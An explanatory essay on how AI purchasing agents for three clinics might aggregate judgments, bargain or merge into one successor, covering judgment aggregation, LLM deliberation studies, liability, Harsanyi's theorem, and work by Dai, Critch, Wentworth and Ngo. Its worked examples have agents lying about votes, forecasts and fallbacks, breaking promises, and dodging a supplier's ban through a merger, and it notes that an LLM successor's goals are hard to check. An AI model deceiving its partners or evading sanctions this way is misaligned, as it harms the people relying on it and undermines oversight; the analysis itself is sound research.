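Dietrich and List prove that members can manipulate any rule that accepts all rational opinions and sometimes lets answers to one question affect its result on another. Premise-based voting, fixed orders and distance rules all meet these conditions. For connected questions like the clinics', no rule that accepts all rational opinions can be at once coherent, immune to manipulation, equally open to every member and neutral between rival positions.

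The theorem shows that members will sometimes be able to manipulate the result. Dietrich and List add that whether they do so depends on what they know about the other votes and whether they care about being truthful. B's lie works only if C votes against reliability, so the clinics could make lying riskier by collecting all the votes before revealing any.

### When language models deliberate

Members could also avoid the dilemma by discussing the questions until their opinions are less scattered, though they don't have to agree completely. Majority voting is coherent for an odd number of members if they can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The group then adopts the judgments of the member in the middle. A, B and C can't line up this way, because each is alone on one question (C on reliability, B on price and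 A on signing) and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

Evidence on whether discussion helps groups of language models is mixed. The four studies in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Deliberation improved the group's judgment more than aggregation alone did, and it also improved the individual models' judgments. The result held only for groups with models from different families.

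In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined 1,980 runs in which five agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. The runs covered 12 topics and 11 configurations of frontier models. The discussions were comparable to human deliberation in procedural quality, but they showed only small gains in what Flechtner calls intersubjective consistency, roughly how far members who agree about the reasons also agree about what to do. These gains came mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. This measure is especially relevant to the clinics, where majority support for the reasons does not carry over to the conclusion.

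Agents can also reach agreement by losing information as they discuss a case. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), several agents discussed cases that a model had judged correctly when it had all the facts, and the group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them. The agents had dropped relevant facts and often drifted towards the position the underlying model already favoured. If A, B and C all run on one model, their agreement may therefore reflect the model's leanings more than the facts about the supplier.

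A coherent group judgment can still be inaccurate. Dietrich and List prove that as a group grows, its median judgment becomes more reliable and the risk of contradiction eventually disappears. Their proof assumes that members judge independently, are equally competent, and are each more likely than not to avoid overestimating and more likely than not to avoid underestimating. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. Copies of one AI model fit them especially poorly because they tend to make the same mistakes.

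Some systems therefore give more weight to models that seem more reliable. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a method that estimates each model's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, without an answer key. The weighted group scored 2.0 percentage points higher than its best member (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6). When that member could also sample eight answers to school mathematics problems, the group led by 1.6 points, and the interval's lower end was zero.

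Weighting votes unequally gives up anonymity but does not by itself solve the discursive dilemma. If A has 40% of the votes and B and C have 30% each, reliability and price each pass with 70%, and signing still fails with 40%. With these opinions, A needs more than half the votes to remove the contradiction, and then A alone decides every question.

### Judgments that most members reject

Under premise-based voting, the joint buyer judges that it should sign, although most of its members disagree. A group can even approve something that all its members oppose. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But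 each claim has two supporters, so the company approves the sacrifice under premise-based voting.

A judgment like this is hard to describe as shorthand for what the members think. A supplier that asked A, B and C whether they wanted to sign would wrongly predict that the joint buyer will refuse. It would predict better by treating the joint buyer as a single agent that thinks the supplier is reliable and the price is fair, and acts on those beliefs.

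List uses this to argue that group agents are real. He says that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without ascribing goals and judgments to it, we have provisional grounds to think it really has them, much as physicists have grounds to believe in electromagnetic fields. He thinks firms and states pass this test, but pedestrians on a street don't. Workers on strike may act together without becoming a group agent.

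A sceptic can reply that the members' votes and the procedure still determine everything the joint buyer thinks, and List accepts this. He argues that the group's judgment on one question may depend on members' opinions about several others, so it can't be worked out from their opinions on that question alone. This seems enough to justify treating the joint buyer as an agent when predicting its behaviour or negotiating with it, but it doesn't show that anything exists beyond the members and the procedure that connects them. The argument is also weak if A makes every decision, because the supplier could then ask A.

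### Moral agency and liability

A group needs more than its own judgments before it can be blamed. List gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible, adapted from his 2011 book with Pettit. The agent must be a moral agent, able to judge its options as right or wrong and to respond to those judgments. It must have the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it. And it must have enough control to choose between its options.

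The joint buyer could be coherent without meeting any of these conditions. It might be unable to recognise that buying up all the gloves in a shortage is wrong, or have no way to find out that other hospitals are running out. It might also have to place whatever orders its members vote for. List thinks well-organised companies can meet all three conditions, for instance through ethics committees whose judgments affect what the company does. This may not carry over to a group of AI agents, because a company might be able to respond to moral reasons only because its human members can. List replies that the capacity could have a different basis in an AI system.

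List wants to hold groups responsible partly to avoid "responsibility gaps", in which no one is fully responsible for a harm that would be blameworthy if a person had caused it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to an extent that seemed adequate. List would have held the company itself responsible. But he does not think a gap is enough to make something responsible, since a hurricane can do great damage without being to blame.

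List extends this reasoning to AI. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or their legal representatives take full responsibility. Developers could program moral rules into a system, which makes compliance easier to check, or train it on examples of good decisions, which may better capture human moral judgment. Where neither works, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even when they are not at fault.

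In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva (2022) rejects both parts of the proposal. He considers the demand for moral agency too strict because it could keep useful systems off the market. A diagnostic tool might make fewer mistakes than doctors without being able to reason about right and wrong, and regulators could still monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous. He also calls moral AI highly theoretical. Today's language models can write fluently about moral reasons, but that does not show that those reasons control what they do.

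Da Silva objects that transferring liability can be unfair. List's argument begins with harms for which no person is fully responsible, and Da Silva finds it odd to respond by making somebody fully liable, especially when the harm is very large and society as a whole benefits from the technology. He adds that people who run companies have agreed to take on legal responsibility and have some control over what the company does, whereas nobody may have similar control over a medical tool that keeps changing after it is sold. If the people who agreed to answer for a company also answer for its AI, he argues, that is ordinary corporate responsibility and AI needs no special rule. As an alternative, he suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

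The fairness objection seems weaker for the joint buyer than for the medical tool. The clinics choose to set up the buyer, they write its mandate, and they can dismiss it, so they can agree in advance to pay for what it does. Insurance would compensate the people it harmed, but accountability also requires a sanction that changes the buyer's conduct. A fund that charged every clinic the same premium, whatever its agent did, would give none of them a reason to replace a dangerous buyer. Premiums that rose after each harmful order would give them a reason, but the clinics would then pay for harm even when they were not at fault, much as under strict liability.

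## Merging several goals into one agent

As long as A, B and C keep their own goals, each may gain by misleading the others, as B did when it lied about the supplier's reliability. A merger would solve this problem by replacing all three with the new agent D. On this view, many agents become fully one only when a single successor pursues an agreed combination of their goals and no member remains to lie, act against the group or leave.

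### A successor built by its founders

The idea that AIs could merge by jointly building a new one comes from Dai's 2008 message comparing trading with merging. The new AI would try to maximise a weighted average of its founders' utility functions and would receive all their information and physical assets. A merged firm has the continuing cost of keeping its staff loyal to its interests. Dai thought AIs could avoid this cost, because the founders would only have to check the new AI's goals while they were building it. He expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show its partner one program and run another, whereas both founders can watch every step in the construction of a new one.

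Under a standing agreement, A, B and C would have to keep watching one another for private purchases and dishonest votes. D would make this unnecessary. It might still choose a bad supplier by mistake, but if the founders built it correctly, it would have no separate interest to put ahead of a clinic's.

Dai suggested that a society of AIs might keep merging voluntarily until only one was left. He also considered agents that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same combined utility function, which should work just as well if a trusted third party could verify and enforce the change. But once only two such groups remained, no third party would be left to do this, so the process might stop there.

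### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem from welfare economics explains why the combination would be a weighted sum. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) is about how a social planner or moral observer should rank outcomes for a society. D would be such a planner for three clinics.

The theorem has three premises. The first is that each member maximises expected utility, which means that it values a gamble at the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If A assigns 10 to a cheap order and 0 to no order, it values a 60% chance of the cheap order at 6. The second premise is that the group, or here D, also maximises expected utility. The third, Pareto indifference, is that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. From these premises it follows that the group's utility is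 a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, which Mongin (1994) writes in essentially this form:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Each a is one member's weight. The constant b never affects a choice because it adds the same amount to every option.

An example shows why no other formula works. Suppose all four agents assign a utility of 0 to buying nothing. Order P gives A a utility of 1 and B and C 0, order Q does the same for B, and order R does the same for C. D values P, Q and R at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A supplier then offers order S, which gives A 0.6, B 0.2 and C 0.2.

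A lottery that selects P with probability 0.6, Q with probability 0.2 and R with probability 0.2 gives each member the same expected utility as S. All three are therefore indifferent between the lottery and S, so by the third premise D must be too. By the second premise, D values the lottery at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.4. D must therefore value S at 0.4, which is the weighted sum of the members' utilities. Similar comparisons determine the value of every other order.

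The premises do not determine the weights. Pareto indifference even allows A's weight to be negative, in which case D would prefer A to do badly. The founders can rule this out by also requiring D to prefer any option that is better for one member and no worse for the others.

D's weighted sum depends on how strong each member's preferences are, so their utilities must be on a common scale. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten wouldn't change any of A's own choices, but it would give A's weight of one-half ten times the effect. The founders must therefore agree how to measure a gain for each of them before "half on price" has a definite meaning.

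The second premise is also open to doubt, because the founders may not want a successor that maximises expected utility. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips and another that wants to do the same with staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. They can't both succeed, but both will fail if they fight a ruinous war or divide the universe equally. A merged AI that weighted the two goals equally would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

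Both agents might accept a coin toss to decide whose goal is pursued, but an agent that maximises expected utility never values a coin toss above the better of its two outcomes. They could toss the coin first and then build a successor that pursued only the winner's goal. That successor would satisfy the second premise, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out before handing over its assets.

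### Where the weights come from

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives weighted sums from Pareto optimality, a condition that self-interested founders have reason to accept. The founders choose a policy, which specifies what the new agent will do in each possible situation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one founder without being worse for another.

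Each policy can be plotted as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The founders can also choose between policies by lot, so the available points form a convex shape, with no dents. A policy is Pareto-optimal if neither founder can gain without the other losing. Every such policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities for some pair of weights, so founders who choose one have made a choice that fits some weights, even if they never discussed them. But a policy that serves only A can also be Pareto-optimal, and B would not agree to it.

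A founder's bargaining power depends partly on how well it would do without a deal. John Nash proposed a rule for such bargains in 1950. It multiplies together the parties' gains over their fallbacks and selects the option with the largest product. If A and B negotiate without C, and each would get a utility of 1 by buying alone, each one's gain is its utility from the deal minus 1.

| Design for D | A's utility | B's utility | Product of gains |
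|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly price | 10 | 4 | 9 × 3 = 27 |
| Balanced | 8 | 8 | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| Mostly speed | 4 | 10 | 3 × 9 = 27 |

The Nash solution is the balanced design, which corresponds to any weight for A between one-third and two-thirds. The founders don't need a common scale to find it, because doubling all of B's utilities, including its fallback, would double every product and leave the choice unchanged.

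If another supplier offers A a private discount that raises its fallback to 9, only the first design leaves A better off than buying alone, so the Nash solution moves to that design. For D to choose it by maximising a weighted sum, A's weight must be at least two-thirds. B still accepts because 4 is better than its fallback of 1, though it gets half of what it would have had before the discount. The clinics' needs have not changed, so a founder's weight may depend more on its alternatives than on the importance of its goals.

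### When the founders' forecasts differ

Harsanyi's formula also requires the founders to agree about probabilities. Dai gave the example of two AIs that find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own, since the expected value of 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and value an attempt at only 1.35, so it would try neither. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

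Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must judge each founder's interests by that founder's own beliefs, so there is no need to average the beliefs. The policy must also give more weight over time to the founder whose beliefs better predicted what the new agent has observed. An agent with this policy could at least do what the two AIs would have done with the safe separately.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the same result and illustrates it with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which in effect settles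 a bet between them, even though neither cares about the colour itself.

No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both people. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If her weight is outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At the two boundaries, the robot is indifferent between two of its options, but one person still expects no more than 20.

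Suppose A and B merge into D with weights of 0.5 each. Before the merger, A gives a glove shortage a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. D multiplies each founder's weight by the probability that founder gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| What happens | A's weight before rescaling | B's weight before rescaling | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
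| Shortage | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No shortage | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

This is the same arithmetic as Bayes's rule for revising beliefs, but it also changes whose goals D serves. After a shortage, D gives more weight to low prices because A was better at predicting shortages. Critch admits this is a little counterintuitive, but founders who reject it give up a bet they both would have wanted.

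Both founders have reason to sign because each expects to gain, although they can't both be right about the chance of a shortage. Under its own forecast, A expects an average weight of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.6875, and B expects 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875 = 0.6875.

Once the shortage arrives, B's side has lost the bet. It would now do better with equal weights, or perhaps with a buyer of its own. Another shortage could make things worse. If the founders' original beliefs also gave a second shortage probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the weights would become 0.9 and 0.1. So although Critch and Russell hope such contracts will make negotiations more successful, they add the condition that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

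After a full merger, B no longer exists to object, and D has no reason to restore B's weight. But B's clinic still exists, its gloves are arriving late, and it may be able to take its business elsewhere. Critch and Russell note that principals usually continue to exist alongside the agent that serves them, and leave this complication to future work. A merger prevents B from defecting, but the clinics would need another way to stop B's clinic from withdrawing.

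The result also assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If A's forecast comes from a warehouse report that B has not seen, B should take the forecast seriously before betting against it. Critch suggests that a founder might accept a lower weight in exchange for such information.

### Contracts that act like a merger

Agents might come to behave like D without planning a merger. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that members of a group have an incentive to sign contracts until the group acts on a single utility function. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it for one with a different topping. Either can veto an exchange. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then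 mushroom.

John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore miss the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, although both would like to end up with pepperoni instead of mushroom. Before the offers begin, they could agree that each will give up his veto.

If one kind of offer is more common than the other, this could be a bad deal for one of them. So they use a lottery to decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the odds so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The only net change is that some chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni, which benefits both.

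Any gap of this kind in a group's preferences leaves room for a similar bargain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without such gaps are stable, and show that a utility function can represent those preferences. Four years earlier, in *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth had instead argued that a market of traders could avoid exploitation without itself maximising a utility function.

The argument has several limits, many of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. They present the idea informally and leave a rigorous version to others. John and David must agree about which offers are likely, or they may find no odds that suit them both, although bets or insurance might help. Their negotiations must not break down. They must also think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they consider each exchange. If they thought ahead at each exchange, the value of a mushroom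 pizza would change as the time left to exchange it ran out, and the contract would need to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

Elliott Thornley, whose work on AI shutdown relies on agents with incomplete preferences, challenged the conclusion in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that the loss comes from a short-sighted veto rule. Under his alternative, the "Caprice Rule", the group rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. A group that foresees the route from mushroom to pepperoni will not settle for mushroom, even without a complete ranking. If it cannot foresee the route, it won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

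Another commenter replied that every arbitrary choice would add to the group's ranking, so its preferences would become complete anyway. Thornley answered that this might take a very long time or never happen, but he conceded that he had not found a reason for such a group to preserve the gaps in its preferences. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, gives a version of Harsanyi's theorem for groups with gaps. It represents the group's preferences by a set of aggregation rules instead of a single weighted sum.

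Thornley's objection seems sound against the claim that a group must complete its preferences to avoid waste. Contracts may still be a convenient way to avoid waste when members can't plan every trade together. But a contract differs from a merger because its parties remain separate agents. A and B could sign one, buy exactly as D would for a year, and still be able to break it.

### Checking the successor and its founders

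A, B and C can read D's utility function and confirm the weights if it is a few lines of code, but there may be no such lines if D runs on a large language model. They could give D trial orders, but D might pass every trial and still weigh price against speed differently in a shortage that nobody thought to simulate.

The check may also go out of date. If the provider updates the model in June, D's goals could change with none of its founders left to notice. The clinics' managers would have to keep monitoring D, which is the kind of continuing burden Dai hoped a merger would avoid. Even a D that never changes may serve them badly, because fixed weights leave no room for a concern the founders failed to include, such as fairness between the clinics.

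The founders can also lie to each other while negotiating, even if they then build exactly the agent they agreed on. In the bargaining example, A gains 2 and B loses 4 if A falsely claims to have a private discount. Critch warns that founders may exaggerate their fallbacks in this way, or misreport their beliefs to make D's decisions seem to affect them more.

The shifting weights can create a further reason to lie. Take a simple case in which B wants only the highest average weight it can get. If it reports a 0.4 chance of a shortage when it believes the chance is 0.3, it loses less weight when a shortage occurs and gives up little when none does. By B's own forecast, lying raises its average weight slightly, from 0.6875 to about 0.692.

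A false vote about a supplier may distort only the decisions that depend on it, but a false report during a merger affects every order D places. A has shut down, so it cannot correct the report. Critch leaves designing a method that rewards honesty to future work. In the meantime, B could ask to see the supplier's written offer and check A's past orders to see how much A was really willing to pay for faster delivery.

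### Debts from before the merger

Dai's proposal covers the founders' information and assets but not what they owe. Suppose that in February A gets a low price from a supplier by promising to order 500 boxes of gloves by the summer. A orders 50 and then merges into D in March.

Recovering the money is the easiest part for the supplier. When companies merge, the surviving company generally takes on the debts of both, and a similar rule for AI agents would let the supplier collect from the accounts that A handed to D. The supplier may also have a claim against A's clinic if A had authority to make the promise. Getting an explanation is harder. D can hand over A's records, but if A never recorded whether it meant to keep the promise, the supplier can't ask it, because A no longer exists after the merger.

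Making D pay does not punish A, though the prospect might have deterred A from breaking its promise. A cares what happens after the merger because D will keep pursuing low prices on its behalf. But a fine on D reduces what it can spend for all three clinics, so A's goals bear only part of the loss and the rest falls on B and C, which did nothing wrong. They therefore have a reason to investigate A's past before they merge. If they find the broken promise, they can insist on a lower weight for A or require its clinic to set money aside for the claim.

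If a supplier relies on bans and has barred A by name, D can still place an order the next morning, much like a sanctioned agent that returns with new credentials. The supplier could extend the ban to any successor that holds A's assets, but this would also punish the other two clinics. It could instead pursue A's clinic, which still exists and can be found. If the founders had not been acting for anyone, the supplier could bill only D.

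## Staying a coalition and still acting together

Once A has shut down, nobody is left to renegotiate how much D cares about low prices. The three buyers could avoid this risk by keeping their own goals and agreeing only on how to make joint decisions. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, calls the result coalitional agency. In his view, a capable agent can be a standing coalition of smaller agents (subagents) that cooperate and compete without giving up their separate goals. He thinks this pattern appears at many scales. In *Coalitional agency*, he describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, and the United States as a coalition of states that still balances their rights against the benefits of central power.

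### Bargaining over how to decide

In 2025 Ngo argued that mergers based on a weighted sum are too inflexible. Suppose a shortage leaves 300 boxes of gloves for two clinics, and A and B each value every extra box for their own clinic as much as the last. Harsanyi's theorem requires a merged agent to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, so all 300 boxes go to the clinic whose agent has the higher weight. With equal weights the merged agent is indifferent to how the boxes are divided, so a supplier could get it to send them all to A's clinic by taking a penny off the price. The founders may have wanted a fair division, but no pair of weights would make the merged agent prefer one.

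A commenter replied that agents with such preferences have nothing to fear. If each clinic is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply, each can expect half the boxes on average, plus a little more because the merged agent always picks the cheaper delivery. And if a clinic values extra boxes less as its storeroom fills up, maximizing a weighted sum will normally divide the boxes between the clinics anyway. Ngo accepted this but thought the deal would fail under less ideal conditions. The founders would have a reason to lie about their delivery costs, and a founder that learned it would get nothing from then on would have a reason to break the deal. A friend of A's could also offer the group cheap gloves on condition that A's clinic received them, which would divert B's money to A.

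The founders cannot foresee every situation, so they cannot prevent all this by agreeing on a policy for each one. Ngo proposes that they bargain instead over methods of making decisions, which also work for problems nobody has thought of yet. He wants these methods to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. A familiar example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If A divided the 300 boxes into two lots and let B pick one, A would make the lots equal because it would expect B to take the larger. The members could also each take sole control of one type of decision, so that A chooses suppliers, B chooses carriers and C sets the rules for inspections.

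### Markets, auctions and votes

For larger groups, Ngo suggests different methods for forecasts, plans and values.

Members could make forecasts through a prediction market, in which they trade shares that pay 1 if, say, a glove shortage occurs and nothing if it doesn't. If A thinks the probability of a shortage is 0.9, it expects to gain by buying at any price below 0.9. If B thinks the probability is 0.3, it expects to gain by selling at any price above 0.3. The market price serves as the group's forecast. After a shortage, A has more money and so more influence on later prices. This resembles Critch's result that a merged agent should give more weight to the founder who predicted better. Ngo takes that result as evidence that bargainers would tend to end up with something like a prediction market.

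Markets work less well for plans, because a plan often works only if one member controls every step. For example, switching to a distant supplier may also require a new carrier and a larger storeroom. Ngo suggests an auction in which members bid for the right to carry out a plan and the winner receives what the plan earns. A member that expects its plan to save 2,000 will not bid more than 2,000, so it has no reason to exaggerate the plan's value.

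Members cannot bet on values in the same way, since no later event will show whether price matters more than quality. For disagreements about values, Ngo favours random ballot voting, in which the group draws one member's vote at random and follows it. Because this rule relies on chance, Arrow's theorem does not exclude it. The rule also encourages compromise. If A and B each prefer a good all-round supplier to an even chance of getting their favourite, they can both switch their votes to that supplier. But members may start from extreme positions to win larger concessions for abandoning them.

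In a coalition with these institutions, market prices would be something like the coalition's beliefs, and vote results would be something like its goals. Ngo hypothesizes that ideal bargainers would often settle on such an arrangement, though he calls the work vague and tentative.

### A coin toss that beats both outcomes

A coalition can also make choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make. Suppose the buyers must give one indivisible contract to either Alder or Birch. Buyer A assigns a utility of 1 to Alder and 0 to Birch, and buyer B does the reverse. If the coalition treats its members equally, it ranks the two suppliers equally. But both members may think a coin toss is fairer than simply choosing either supplier, in which case the coalition strictly prefers the toss to both of its possible results.

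Expected-utility theory rests on four axioms, usually called completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the first three as relatively uncontroversial and the fourth as the source of most of the theory's structure. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of them an agent prefers. The coalition ranks Alder and Birch equally, so if each is mixed with an even chance of Birch, it must rank the two mixtures equally. The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second is Birch for certain. The toss must therefore be as good as Birch, which contradicts the coalition's preference.

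In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that preferences satisfying the four axioms maximise expected utility. Garrabrant's weaker standard lets an agent strictly prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes. Nash's bargaining rule does too if it multiplies the members' expected gains. With fallbacks of 0, Alder scores 1 × 0 = 0 and Birch scores 0 × 1 = 0, but the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

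The usual defence of the axiom is that anyone who violates it can be exploited. If the coin selects Birch and the coalition then applies Nash's rule again, Birch scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25. The coalition would pay a small fee to toss again, and another fee after that. It can avoid these fees only by sticking to the result of the first toss. Garrabrant thinks rational agents should be able to secure fairness through earlier agreements like this, but A then has to support a contract that gives it nothing.

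One can also keep the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Birch after a fair toss" and "Birch because B insisted" would then count as different outcomes, and an expected-utility maximiser could value the first more highly. This seems reasonable if the members care about fairness for its own sake. However, if theorists can redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the axiom no longer rules out much behaviour. The clinics can sometimes avoid the problem. If they sign a new contract every month, for instance, they can alternate between Alder and Birch.

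### Wholes and parts of the same kind

A voting rule or a market is a different kind of thing from the agents that use it. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit describes this as a serious gap in the theory of agents made of other agents. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract represents the members as agents but not the group, so it cannot be applied again when the group becomes a member of something larger. The joint buyer, for instance, might join a regional purchasing association, which might then bargain with a national one.

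Kulveit wants a theory that describes wholes and parts as the same type of object and represents their goals and beliefs. He also wants it to describe conflicts between levels, including those in which a whole gains agency at its parts' expense. For example, the joint buyer might gradually stop sharing suppliers' prices with A until A could no longer buy alone. A whole can also have goals about its parts, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit hopes a good theory could even express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when people had scattered insights from war and board games but no common mathematics.

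Critics object that many agents have no agents inside them. A simple chess program searches moves and scores positions by a fixed rule, and calling its components subagents explains nothing. Ngo answers that the division into subagents eventually ends with very simple agents with narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second. This avoids an infinite regress but doesn't show that every interesting agent has subagents.

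Having agents as parts also doesn't make the whole an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, requires evidence that the collective itself renews the constraints that hold it together, has its own standard of what counts as surviving, and measures and controls things in ways that its parts' agency does not fully explain. Institutions can remember, coordinate and plan without meeting this test. Three skilled buyers could likewise form a group that has no goals of its own.

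### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models both a whole agent and the agents that make it up as probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. This fits a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, but the distribution also represents the agent's goals. The idea comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to bring them about.

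An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because language models train to maximise the log-probability of their training text. To combine n agents, they multiply the agents' probabilities after raising each to the power of that agent's weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. This is called logarithmic pooling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant. D also uses a weighted sum, but it always picks the best option, whereas the group draws its action at random from the pooled distribution.

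Suppose A and B share a favourite supplier but have different second choices. With equal weights, their distributions combine as follows. The table also includes the linear pool, which averages the probabilities.

| | Shared favourite | A's second choice | B's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

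On its own, A has an expected score of −0.358. In the logarithmic pool this rises to −0.318, and by symmetry B gains as much. The logarithmic pool multiplies the members' probabilities, which heavily penalises any outcome that even one member dislikes and so gives more probability to the favourite they share. In the linear pool, both members' scores fall to −0.445. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never help one member without hurting another. A linear pool amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which is also how Ngo's random ballot works if the members don't bargain first.

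With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling cannot make both members better off either. If A gives Alder a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79. This helps B, which favours Alder and now gets it more often, but hurts A. If A gives Alder 0.8 and B gives it 0.2, the pool gives it 0.5 and both do worse than under their own distributions. With a third outcome, everyone can gain, because members can move probability away from the outcomes they disagree about. A gain is not guaranteed, though, and for some sets of agents no choice of weights benefits everyone.

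In this model, if A splits into two subagents that share its weight and whose pooled distribution equals A's, the group's distribution does not change. So A gains no influence by copying itself, as long as the copies must share its original weight. But an arrangement that benefits A as a whole may leave one of its subagents worse off. For example, every member of the joint buyer could be satisfied while a part of A that handles returns loses out.

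In the model, an agent that stays out of the group gets outcomes drawn from its own distribution, whereas a real buyer that left the clinics' coalition would get whatever it could buy alone with its own 40,000. The model has no money or outside offers, so it can't be used to work out when a member would do better by leaving. It also doesn't let an agent become more decisive by itself. If it did, A could raise its expected score to −0.105 without B's help by always choosing the shared favourite. Some of the benefit of joining therefore comes from wavering less, which a real buyer could do alone.

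The formula also assumes that members report their probabilities honestly. Suppose A claims to give B's second choice a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and adds the difference to its own second choice. A's expected score, calculated with its true distribution, rises from −0.318 to about −0.198. Logarithmic pooling can therefore reward the kind of lie that Ngo's markets and auctions are meant to discourage.

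Lee and colleagues mainly apply the model to conflicting tendencies inside a single language model. They caution that the components it describes need not match any identifiable persona or circuit in the language model. For groups of separate agents, the results are better evidence of which compromises are possible than of which groups will form or last.

### Whether the coalition would last

One critic of Ngo's proposal argued that such coalitions are inherently unstable because their members may pick a leader at random, after which the group maximises the leader's expected utility. In the choice between Alder and Birch, this leaves A and B no worse off, since tossing for a leader gives them the same chances as tossing for a supplier. Ngo replied that in general a random leader is far from Pareto-optimal. If A and B both assign a utility of 0.8 to a third supplier, Cedar, they would each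 prefer Cedar to a random leader, which gives each an expected utility of only 0.5.

This is a good reply to the charge about random leaders, but a merger avoids the same waste. D would also choose Cedar if it gave A and B equal weight. Another commenter similarly argued that two AIs would always want a Pareto-optimal merger and would therefore build an expected-utility maximiser. Ngo answers that people rarely trust anyone with that much power. A married couple might avoid inconsistent decisions by letting one spouse decide everything in both their interests, but the other would have no assurance that this would continue. Each therefore keeps some power, even if this causes some inefficiency. Ngo's argument is weaker if founders can verify a successor's goals as easily as Dai expected, and stronger if D runs on a language model that nobody fully understands.

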